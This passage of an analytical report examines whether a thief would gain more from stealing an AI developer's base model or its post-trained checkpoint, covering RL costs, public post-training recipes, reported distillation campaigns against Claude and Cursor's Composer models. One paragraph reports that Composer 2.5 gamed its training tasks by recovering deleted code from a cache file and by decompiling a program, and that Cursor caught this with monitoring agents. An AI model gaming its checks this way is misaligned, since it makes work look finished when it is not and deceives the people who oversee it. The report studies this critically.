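Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that more inference is often cheaper than more RL for problems a model can solve at all. Its main objection is that Ord relies too heavily on a few graphs. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the graphs contain few points, and the slope of such a line often depends on details that outsiders can't see. Another study, at much smaller scale, found that performance rose more than twice as steeply with an improved RL method as with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the cost, and has probably become more efficient since.

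The second objection is that long answers may not stay expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch AI says benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

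Ord's budget arithmetic is convincing on the available evidence, because once RL costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase is very expensive whatever the slope is. His figure of 10,000 is much less certain, because it comes from one company's early RL on mathematics contests, and a better algorithm would change it.

Ord's rule implies that a thief with a base model could do a tenth of the developer's RL and make up the difference by letting the model write about three times as much. A spy agency with a few important questions could easily afford the extra inference, but a company with millions of customers would have to pay for it every day. Epoch AI points out that RL also lets models do some long tasks that no amount of inference would have let them do before, and for those the thief would have to do the training. If Epoch AI is also right that RL methods are improving quickly,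 the training gets cheaper to repeat each year, so the post-training in an older stolen file is worth less than what its developer paid.

### Why compute spent does not measure value

The table's cost shares for R1, about 95% base and 5% post-training, don't show how much of the model's value came from each stage, because R1 needed both: RL on a randomly initialised network would have produced nothing, and V3-Base without post-training would have been of little use to DeepSeek's customers.

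The value of a theft is better measured by what the particular thief would have to spend to replace the missing part. A competent team with V3-Base could have approximated R1 for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars in chip time. Stealing R1 itself would have saved that team the money, some months and the risk of failure. A thief without such a team could not have reproduced R1's training for what DeepSeek spent.

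Post-training can also save far more than it costs. In Epoch AI's example, $2 million of post-training replaces $180 million of pretraining. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI researcher, reports that the company rebuilt GPT-5's post-training from scratch after an early version fell short of internal targets, and that the gains equalled those from ten times as much pretraining compute. This claim is second-hand and comes from an employee speaking on launch day, so it deserves little weight alone. The size of any such saving also depends on the test, because reasoning training greatly improves a model's mathematics but adds very little to its store of facts.

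A count of GPU-hours leaves out the other things a developer pays for. Pretraining text came mostly from the internet, but people have to build most RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that a replica of a commercial website, where a model can practise ordering a meal or booking a car, often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. That is at least several million dollars for one kind of environment. They believe that Surge, which supplies laboratories with expert-written tasks and grading, has annual revenue near $1 billion. Most of this spending is for post-training.

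A developer buys an environment once and uses it for every later model, so its recorded spending on the latest model may include very little for environments. A thief who starts with only the base model has to pay for the whole collection. But laboratories also save records of their models' attempts in these environments and use them in mid-training, so their new base models already contain some of what earlier models learned there. As this practice spreads, a developer's spending on post-training one model raises the value of its next base model.

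### Most research spending goes on other things

Both checkpoints come from what the industry calls the final training run, meaning all the pretraining and post-training that went into a released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of such runs with three companies' total spending on R&D computing. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the released models from their size and training data.

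| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct. 2024 to Sept. 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, machine-written training data and models that the companies never released. These numbers are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, although the total still includes any research that went into them. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a long, well-planned run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation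 than of the spending.

A thief who copies a checkpoint avoids paying for the training run. The thief also benefits from the developer's experiments, because the model already reflects the choices they showed to be best, and it can be used without knowing how the developer arrived at them. But the file doesn't include the failed experiments, the reasons for the choices, or the people who would know what to try next. A thief who wanted to build a successor to OpenAI's best model of 2024 would have had perhaps $480 million worth of training, but little of what the company had learned from the other $4.5 billion.

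Companies that lag behind may need less of that research. Denain and Wu reason that a follower can use publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leaders' models to learn which ideas work, skip many of the failures, and spend a larger share of its money on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and so does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because their estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

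They also don't divide research spending between pretraining and post-training, which would be more useful for comparing the checkpoints than the cost of either run. A thief who takes the finished model gets the results of both kinds of research, while one who takes the base model misses the post-training results. How serious that loss is depends on how much post-training research is already public.

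## Which parts of post-training are public and which are not

Post-training a stolen base model takes six ingredients: the algorithm that updates the weights, settings such as learning rates and the length and order of the stages, example answers for supervised fine-tuning, RL environments, graders that score the model's attempts, and infrastructure that runs thousands of attempts at once. Anyone can download good versions of some of these. The algorithms are the most public, since DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024 and several of the projects described above used it or a variant. Environments for long practical tasks are probably the least public.

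### A fully open recipe

After pretraining, early instruction-following models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT received supervised fine-tuning and were then trained on people's preferences between answers. Most developers of later, more successful models disclosed little about their data, code or training recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that open attempts at post-training did well on chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following exact instructions. The institute released the data and tools for its recipe and also reported the ideas that had failed, which outsiders rarely see.

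Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the Tülu methods to a family of models whose pretraining was also public, and finished with RL on automatically checked answers. Olmo 3, from late 2025, is the next generation. For this one, Ettinger and colleagues released the training data for every stage, the code, the training logs and all the intermediate checkpoints. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model went through six stages:

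| Stage | Training material | Time and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering | about 1.5 days on 1,024 |
| Long texts | 100 billion tokens, including long scientific documents | about 1 day on 1,024 |
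| Supervised fine-tuning | Machine-written examples with long reasoning | 36 hours on 1,024 (four trial runs), then 12 hours of testing |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours for a set of trial runs on 64 chips each, but several days with crashes |
| RL | Problems in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat | about 5 days, then 21 more on 224 chips for version 3.1 |

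The nine days of post-training on 1,024 chips come to about 221,000 GPU-hours, or $440,000 at $2 an hour. The 21 extra days of RL add about $226,000. Someone could repeat all of it on a base of the same size for less than $700,000 in chip time, and probably much less, because the preference-tuning runs used only a fraction of the cluster. They also wouldn't need to repeat the earlier experiments, in which Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before quickly applying it to the larger one.

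The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is good for its size. It scores 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 78.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on about six times as much text, scores 80.8% and 70.9%. The finished OLMo 2 of the same size scored 4.6% and 0.9%. Both the base and the post-training changed between the two generations, so post-training doesn't account for all of the gain, but the base's score on the MATH test rose only from 31.0% to 43.8%. Knowledge improved much less. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the new model scores 30.9%, which is lower than OLMo 2's 37.2%, and it trails Qwen 3 by ten points on graduate-level science questions. A thief can therefore already use the public recipe to train a model to solve problems with checkable answers, but the recipe won't supply facts that the base never learned.

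Some of the preparation for reasoning also happens before post-training begins, and a thief who steals a base model trained this way gets the benefit of that work. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training data, and they chose between candidate mixtures partly by testing how well the resulting base models responded to post-training.

Ettinger and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with other published recipes. Most open research on RL starts from bases whose training data only the developer has seen. If that data included the test problems, rewards unrelated to whether the answer is right can raise scores as much as correct rewards do, and sometimes a better prompt format helps more than the RL. To avoid this in its own experiments with RL directly on the base, the institute filtered the problems against all of the base's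 training data. A thief who steals a base without its training data can't do that, and could mistake recalled test answers for progress.

### What DeepSeek disclosed with V4

Olmo 3 is small by current standards. The most detailed recent account of post-training at a much larger scale comes from DeepSeek, which released V4 in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's model card, the Pro version has 1.6 trillion weights and Flash has 284 billion, and anyone can download both the base and the finished checkpoint of each. Each finished checkpoint is a smaller file than its base, because DeepSeek stores most of its weights in half a byte each instead of a full byte.

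*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company got from one to the other. For each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or instruction following, the engineers fine-tuned the base on examples from that field and then ran RL with GRPO. This gave them a set of experts, each strong in one area. For V3.2, DeepSeek had asked such specialists to write examples for the final model to imitate. For V4, the final model writes the answers itself, and the experts supply a judgement on every token of them. DeepSeek calls this on-policy distillation. It trains the final model, $\pi_S$, to reduce its distance from an expert, $\pi_T$:

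$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer written by the final model, and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. Suppose the final model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the expert would have given it 0.1. The token adds $\log 6\approx1.79$ to the distance, and training makes it less likely. If the expert would have given it 0.9, the token contributes $-0.41$, and training makes it more likely. Unlike in GRPO, every token gets its own score.

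The method needs the teacher's probabilities, and a customer of a closed model normally sees only its text. Someone who has stolen the finished model can read the probability of every token and use the model to train others, as DeepSeek used its expert models to train V4. Copying the model's answers from outside can't fully match this advantage. The method works best when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, as two checkpoints from one laboratory usually do.

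DeepSeek disclosed the method but not most of the materials. The model card links to the weights and to code for running the model and formatting messages. It doesn't link to the training examples, the RL problems or the reward models that scored the experts' attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* says each reward model was tailored to its field's definition of success, so an outsider would have to work out those definitions and train equivalent reward models.

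Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an article by the company that hosts the model's files, describes the infrastructure DeepSeek used to train V4's agent skills. The model used real tools inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a mistake does no damage. DeepSeek's platform, DSec, can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on one cluster. They range from a single function call to a complete virtual machine, and the training software controls them all in the same way. DSec loads each sandbox quickly to avoid holding up training. If something interrupts an attempt, DSec can resume it without repeating the actions already taken.

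### Why agent training is harder to copy

The table below shows roughly which post-training ingredients are public and which are private. The private column is partly inferred, because closed laboratories don't publish lists of what they withhold.

| Ingredient | Public | Mostly private |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO, preference optimization, on-policy distillation | Closed laboratories' own refinements |
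| Settings | Olmo 3's, for 7 and 32 billion weights | Those for the largest models |
| Example answers | Olmo 3's sets for each stage | Experts' answers and records of earlier models' attempts |
| RL environments | Mathematics, code and instruction problems, and Prime Intellect's collection | Replicas of websites and workplaces, and other long agent tasks |
| Graders | Answer checkers and software tests | Reward models and experts' marking schemes |
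| Infrastructure | Olmo 3's and Prime Intellect's training software | Very large sandbox platforms |

A mathematics environment is little more than a list of questions with their answers and a short program that compares two numbers. A paper can describe it well enough for a competent programmer to rebuild it in about a day. An agent environment also has to contain something for the agent to act on. For example, a replica of an airline's website for practising bookings needs flights, prices, a payment page and a database, and it has to return to exactly the same state before each attempt. The grader has to check the database to confirm that the model booked the right flight on the right date, and only once. Somebody also has to watch the attempts for reward hacking, such as writing directly to the database, and fix whatever allowed it.

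Kourabi and Patel estimate that a website replica costs about $20,000, so a few hundred would be expensive but affordable. A company with a stolen base model could commission them openly, since the supplier need not know about the theft. A criminal group would find that harder. Even with the money, neither would necessarily know which tasks are worth buying.

Time is another obstacle. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps took 198 hours, or a little over a minute each. If each attempt involved half an hour of work with tools, and every step waited for its attempts to finish, the same number of steps would take 5,200 hours, or about seven months. Developers can shorten this by taking fewer steps with many more attempts in each, and by letting the model keep making new attempts while its weights are being updated. This is why DeepSeek needs so many sandboxes at once. Sandbox faults also harm the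 training, because an attempt that fails when a server crashes looks just like a wrong answer.

### Copying post-training through a model's answers

A rival who buys access to a finished model can also acquire its post-training by distillation, without stealing any files. Imitating R1's full reasoning can work much better than running RL on the same base model, as DeepSeek found with Qwen2.5-32B. RL needs many attempts to find methods that work, and example answers already show the methods it found.

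Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most specific account from a company that believes it was a target. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

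The requests concentrated on what post-training adds. MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, and Moonshot targeted those as well as computer use and image analysis. DeepSeek asked for reasoning on many kinds of tasks. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, making Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's own RL. Anthropic adds that such campaigns can aim to generate tens of thousands of new RL tasks. Examples, graders, and at least the written part of environments can therefore leak through a model's answers, while the other three of the six ingredients (sandboxes, training software and settings) do not.

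DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than MiniMax, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. The first round of fine-tuning for R1 used only a few thousand examples and the last round used about 800,000, so 150,000 good answers could improve a model noticeably in a narrow field. But if most of the exchanges were gradings, each would have produced little more than a score, and 150,000 scores are few compared with the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek's programs marked for R1-Zero.

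Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It has an obvious interest in the matter, and in the same post it argues for the chip export controls it has long supported. It is also one of the few parties that can see the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

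### The official accusation and China's reply

Other American companies reported similar activity in the same month. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google found attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told federal agencies in a memo that groups mostly based in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models.

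The government's most detailed account followed on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other skills. The agencies repeatedly list "SFT" and "RL" among the things taken, which fits the idea that training on a model's outputs mainly transfers its post-training.

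Parts of the advisory are inconsistent or thinly supported. It states that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Grok 4, released in July 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so Grok 4 and GPT-5 could not have helped train the original versions. The agencies may have meant later updates with the same names, but GPT-5 still falls outside their own dates. The 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies also say that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state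 direction. These faults don't refute the general charge, which Anthropic had supported with more precise evidence, but they make the advisory a weak source for what went into any particular model.

China rejected the accusation the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of the ministry's response. The ministry calls the accusation baseless and describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models. It threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also calls the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair, but doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)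 reports that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to its own technological strength, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The charge of double standards has some basis. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over the material they trained on, and that AI developers commonly distil one another's models for legitimate purposes. Neither fact shows whether the copying happened or how well it worked.

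### Whether the base is the scarcer prize

These campaigns suggest a reason to steal the base model. If rivals can get post-training from published recipes and the finished model's answers, the base, which no customer ever uses, is the part they can't get.

The case of Kimi K3 gives the argument some support, if the agencies are right about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes longer than a few weeks, so any Fable 5 data must have gone into the last stages of training, and Moonshot still had to produce the base model itself.

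DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest that a larger base mainly adds factual knowledge. With the longest reasoning allowed, Flash scores 94.8% and Pro 95.2% on a February 2026 mathematics contest, although Flash has less than a fifth as many weights. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, Flash scores 34.1% and Pro 57.9%. Their bases scored 30.1% and 55.2% on the same test, so post-training seems to have added very little knowledge to either model, though the comparison isn't exact because DeepSeek gave the bases 25 solved examples in the prompt. A rival that copied reasoning from a much larger model would probably still lack most of that model's knowledge, and would need a larger base to hold it.

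Alibaba's choices may support the same conclusion. It published the post-trained Qwen 3 32B but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, never released the base model. Alibaba was evidently willing to let competitors use the finished model, but it may not have wanted to give them the best starting point for building their own. It could also have had a more ordinary reason, such as not wanting to support another file. DeepSeek gives away V4-Pro-Base, so even a very large base model would be worth stealing only if it were clearly better than the free ones. Outsiders can't tell how much better the closed laboratories' base models are, because those companies seldom publish scores for them.

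The argument's other assumption, that post-training leaks freely, is weaker. Closed laboratories generally don't show customers a model's full reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, treats the extraction of that reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of distillation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Such a reconstruction probably reads like a tidy solution and would tend to leave out the false starts and corrections that made R1's long answers useful as training examples. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a rival can still use Claude's final answers as an answer key for its own RL, or have Claude grade attempts. A thief with the finished file gets all of the reasoning, because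 the model writes it out on the thief's own machines.

A distiller's access to the model is uncertain too. Anthropic bans accounts and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without affecting honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld explains that this could include giving shallower reasoning without telling the customer. A rival would then have to check everything it collected, and the agencies say that the Chinese companies already have systems for detecting such countermeasures. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (May 2026), Tom Uren doubted that the government's plans would worry China's laboratories much. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts suggests he had a point, because the resellers replace each banned account with a new one. Distillation is better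 than theft in one respect, because MiniMax could switch to Anthropic's newest model within a day, whereas a stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft.

The answer then depends on how much ability the copying transfers, and the accusers have published very little about that. Anthropic gives counts of accounts and exchanges. The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they give no figure for either effect in their summary. The Frontier Model Forum says only that the result depends in part on how many answers the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add new restrictions. DeepSeek's figures for Qwen2.5-32B don't settle this, because they come from a teacher model that showed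 all its reasoning, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Rivals most need help with long agent tasks, where a copied transcript shows only one path through a system that may respond differently the next time.

A convincing experiment would be to post-train the same base model with and without answers copied from the finished model, then compare the two versions on tasks the copied answers don't cover. An American laboratory could do this with its own models, using only the outputs a customer sees. If the version trained on copied answers performed nearly as well as the finished model, the base model would be the better one to steal for anyone able to train it. If it performed much worse, much of the value of post-training would be available only to the developer or someone who stole the finished weights.

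## Building on weights that another company has finished

Anysphere, usually known by the name of its product, Cursor, has done the closest lawful counterpart to what a capable thief would do. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model specialised for programming, which it built by taking the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and training them further on a very large scale.

Outsiders soon worked out where the weights came from, and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* mentions a controversy about transparency. Moonshot responded in a statement on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), congratulating Cursor and explaining that it used K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A thief who sold a product built on stolen weights might be identified just as quickly.

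### Choosing a foundation

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared three open models, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. The researchers quizzed the models on programming facts, using questions that an earlier Composer model had needed to look up during its work. To test memory, they gave each model a long series of edits to a file, asked it to write out the resulting file, and measured how far the answer was from the correct text. They also added up each model's prediction loss over Cursor's private code, which no outside developer could have trained on.

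| Model | Programming facts (% correct) | Distance from correct file (lower is better) | Loss on private code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests but scored far lower on knowledge of programming facts. Cursor chose K2.5 because its overall results were strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The researchers deliberately ignored the models' scores as programming agents, because RL changes those skills so much that the starting score poorly predicts the final one. A thief who planned a lot of RL could likewise care more about a checkpoint's knowledge than its existing skill with tools. That favours the base model, since most of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

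### More pretraining, then practice in the product

Cursor began with continued pretraining on text that was mostly code. Most of the compute went into training on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the sequence length to 256,000 tokens, and the stage ended with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. The model's loss on Cursor's private code fell steadily during the run.

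To test whether lower loss leads to better results after RL, the researchers ran a side experiment on Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each version on the same small dataset, and then gave all three the same RL run. Versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, but the result agrees with what Shen and colleagues found in chess. It also suggests that someone who holds another company's weights can improve them with continued pretraining before starting RL.

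Cursor built copies of its own product for RL. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual machine with a full development environment, and Cursor's platform could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines on one cluster. Cursor also ran a second copy of its server software for training, so the model trained with nearly the same tools it would later use for customers.

The algorithm was a relative of GRPO, but Cursor dropped the step that divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all solve a task but one is slightly clumsy in style, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.0043, and dividing by it gives the clumsy attempt an advantage of $-1.73$. In GRPO, a single correct answer among three wrong ones gets $+1.73$, so a trivial difference in style would have as much influence as getting the answer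 right. Without the division, the clumsy attempt's advantage is $-0.0075$.

Style mattered because Cursor rewarded more than working code. It added rewards for clear communication and good coding style, and penalties for faults such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also charged the model for effort, using

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=2$, for example, this becomes $x/(1+x)$. The first unit of effort then costs 0.5, while the tenth adds less than 0.01. A penalty of this shape pushes the model to be quick on easy requests but hardly discourages it from continuing with a long task.

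Some of the difficulties came from K2.5's design. The model has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, and a small part of the network decides which. The software that generated attempts and the software that learned from them sometimes chose different weights for the same token, which added noise to the training. Cursor had the first program record its choices so that the second could repeat them. The researchers also found that a faster, approximate form of division in one number format made training diverge after about a hundred steps. A thief would have to find and fix faults like these too, probably without a partner such as Fireworks, which ran the model during Cursor's RL.

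RL raised both the average score and the best score among several attempts, on held-out tasks and on Cursor's own benchmark. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary for Cursor's website, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions as well as repeating familiar ones more often. That is plausible for long tasks, but it doesn't settle the dispute over pass@k. In the mathematics experiments, base models often overtook their RL versions only after dozens or hundreds of attempts, and running that many would be expensive when each is a long programming session.

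### What the extra training achieved

The table compares Composer 2 with the K2.5 checkpoint that Moonshot published. Moonshot tested K2.5 in its own setup, and Cursor tested it again in the software that Composer uses. Scores are percentages.

| Test | K2.5, Moonshot's result | K2.5, Cursor's result | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
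| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Cursor's model scores 25 points higher than K2.5 on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in several programming languages, the gain is almost nine points by Cursor's measurement of K2.5 but less than one by Moonshot's. Cursor describes the two models as similar on that test.

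CursorBench favours Composer because Cursor's engineers drew the tasks from their own sessions, and Cursor trained the model for the same kind of work in the same software. But the tasks are harder in some respects than those in the public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 on CursorBench and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9, so by Cursor's measure the extra training brought K2.5 level with the best closed models of March 2026 at this kind of work.

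Composer 2.5 followed in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it uses the same K2.5 checkpoint, but Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model cheated in one case by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and in another by decompiling a finished program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor used monitoring agents to find these tricks.

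Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in very long attempts, where it's hard to tell from one final score which step went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a list of the available tools just before that step and records how the list changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to make the better choice without the list. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher, so it doesn't require a stronger model.

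The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives Composer 2.5 a score of 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points above Composer 2. Both versions began with the same K2.5 checkpoint, so the improvement came from Cursor's work. Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents provides some outside confirmation of the model's quality. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third with 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65.

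### How much of the computing was Cursor's

On the day of Moonshot's statement, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). The Decoder reports that Cursor put its own share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85%. BestHub describes a chart from Cursor that splits the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and K2.5.

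Cursor's technical report gives no split, and neither does the text of its announcement of Composer 2.5. The figures therefore depend on one employee's post and on press accounts of a chart. Moonshot's own numbers do support one detail. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team, explains that Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion tokens and then used about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, which has the same number of weights in use. Each part took roughly

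$$6\times(32\times10^9)\times(15\times10^{12})\approx2.9\times10^{24}\ \text{operations},$$

so equal shares are what the chart should show.

If those two runs make up a quarter of Composer 2's total, Cursor's own training took about $1.7\times10^{25}$ operations, and the 85% figure implies about $3.3\times10^{25}$ for Composer 2.5. The lower figure is enough to pretrain a model of this size on 90 trillion tokens. Cursor is unlikely to have had that much useful code, so most of the computing probably went into RL. Cursor may have counted chip time rather than operations, in which case the number of operations would be smaller, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

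The ratio leaves out much of what went into the model. Robinson's phrase, "compute spent on the final model", excludes both companies' trial runs and abandoned experiments, as well as the work of designing tasks and graders. It isn't clear whether it includes Moonshot's post-training of K2.5. Cursor has also used earlier Composer models to set up RL environments, and has trained on users' interactions with its product. No other company has those interactions, and a thief would have no legitimate way to collect them.

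This case offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Cursor used three to six times as much computing to train K2.5 further as Moonshot had used to pretrain it, and someone who took only Moonshot's weights would have had a model 25 points worse on CursorBench. That supports the view that a finished model is worth more to a thief. But Cursor also showed that a company with chips, engineers and its own tasks can start from someone else's weights and nearly match the leading laboratories in one field. For a thief with those resources, the starting weights are the part worth stealing, because it can do the remaining training itself.

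Cursor stopped building on K2.5 once it had the chips to train its own base model. In May it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The tool has since become Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor may have had commercial or political reasons for moving away from a Chinese model, but the decision also suggests that it expected a larger base model to bring improvements that more post-training of K2.5 would not.

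### The foundation was probably already a finished model

When Cursor calls K2.5 its base model, it seems to mean only the model it started from. The K2.5 checkpoint that Moonshot published was already fully post-trained. Moonshot had fine-tuned it on answers from its earlier models and from unreleased expert models, with some help from human annotators, and then run RL on tasks that included reasoning, programming, tool use and images.

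Cursor says in its announcement that both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 use the "open-source checkpoint" of K2.5, which suggests that Cursor started from the published weights. Moonshot could have supplied an unpublished base model through its commercial arrangement with Cursor, but neither company mentions one in its account of the work. Composer 2 therefore almost certainly began with weights that Moonshot had already trained to reason, follow instructions and use tools.

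A finished model can still go through continued pretraining and RL. A thief who wants a foundation for new training therefore doesn't necessarily need the checkpoint from before post-training, which removes part of the case for stealing a base model.

However, developers who can choose among a model's checkpoints often start from one earlier than the finished version. Moonshot made K2.5 from a checkpoint near the end of K2's pretraining, although it also had the finished K2 and its reasoning version. DeepSeek likewise returned to V3-Base for the last rounds of R1's training. Moonshot's choice is probably weak evidence about Cursor's situation, since another 15 trillion tokens of pretraining would have overwritten much of K2's post-training anyway. But it suggests that a laboratory planning a major new stage of pretraining sees no advantage in starting from the finished version.

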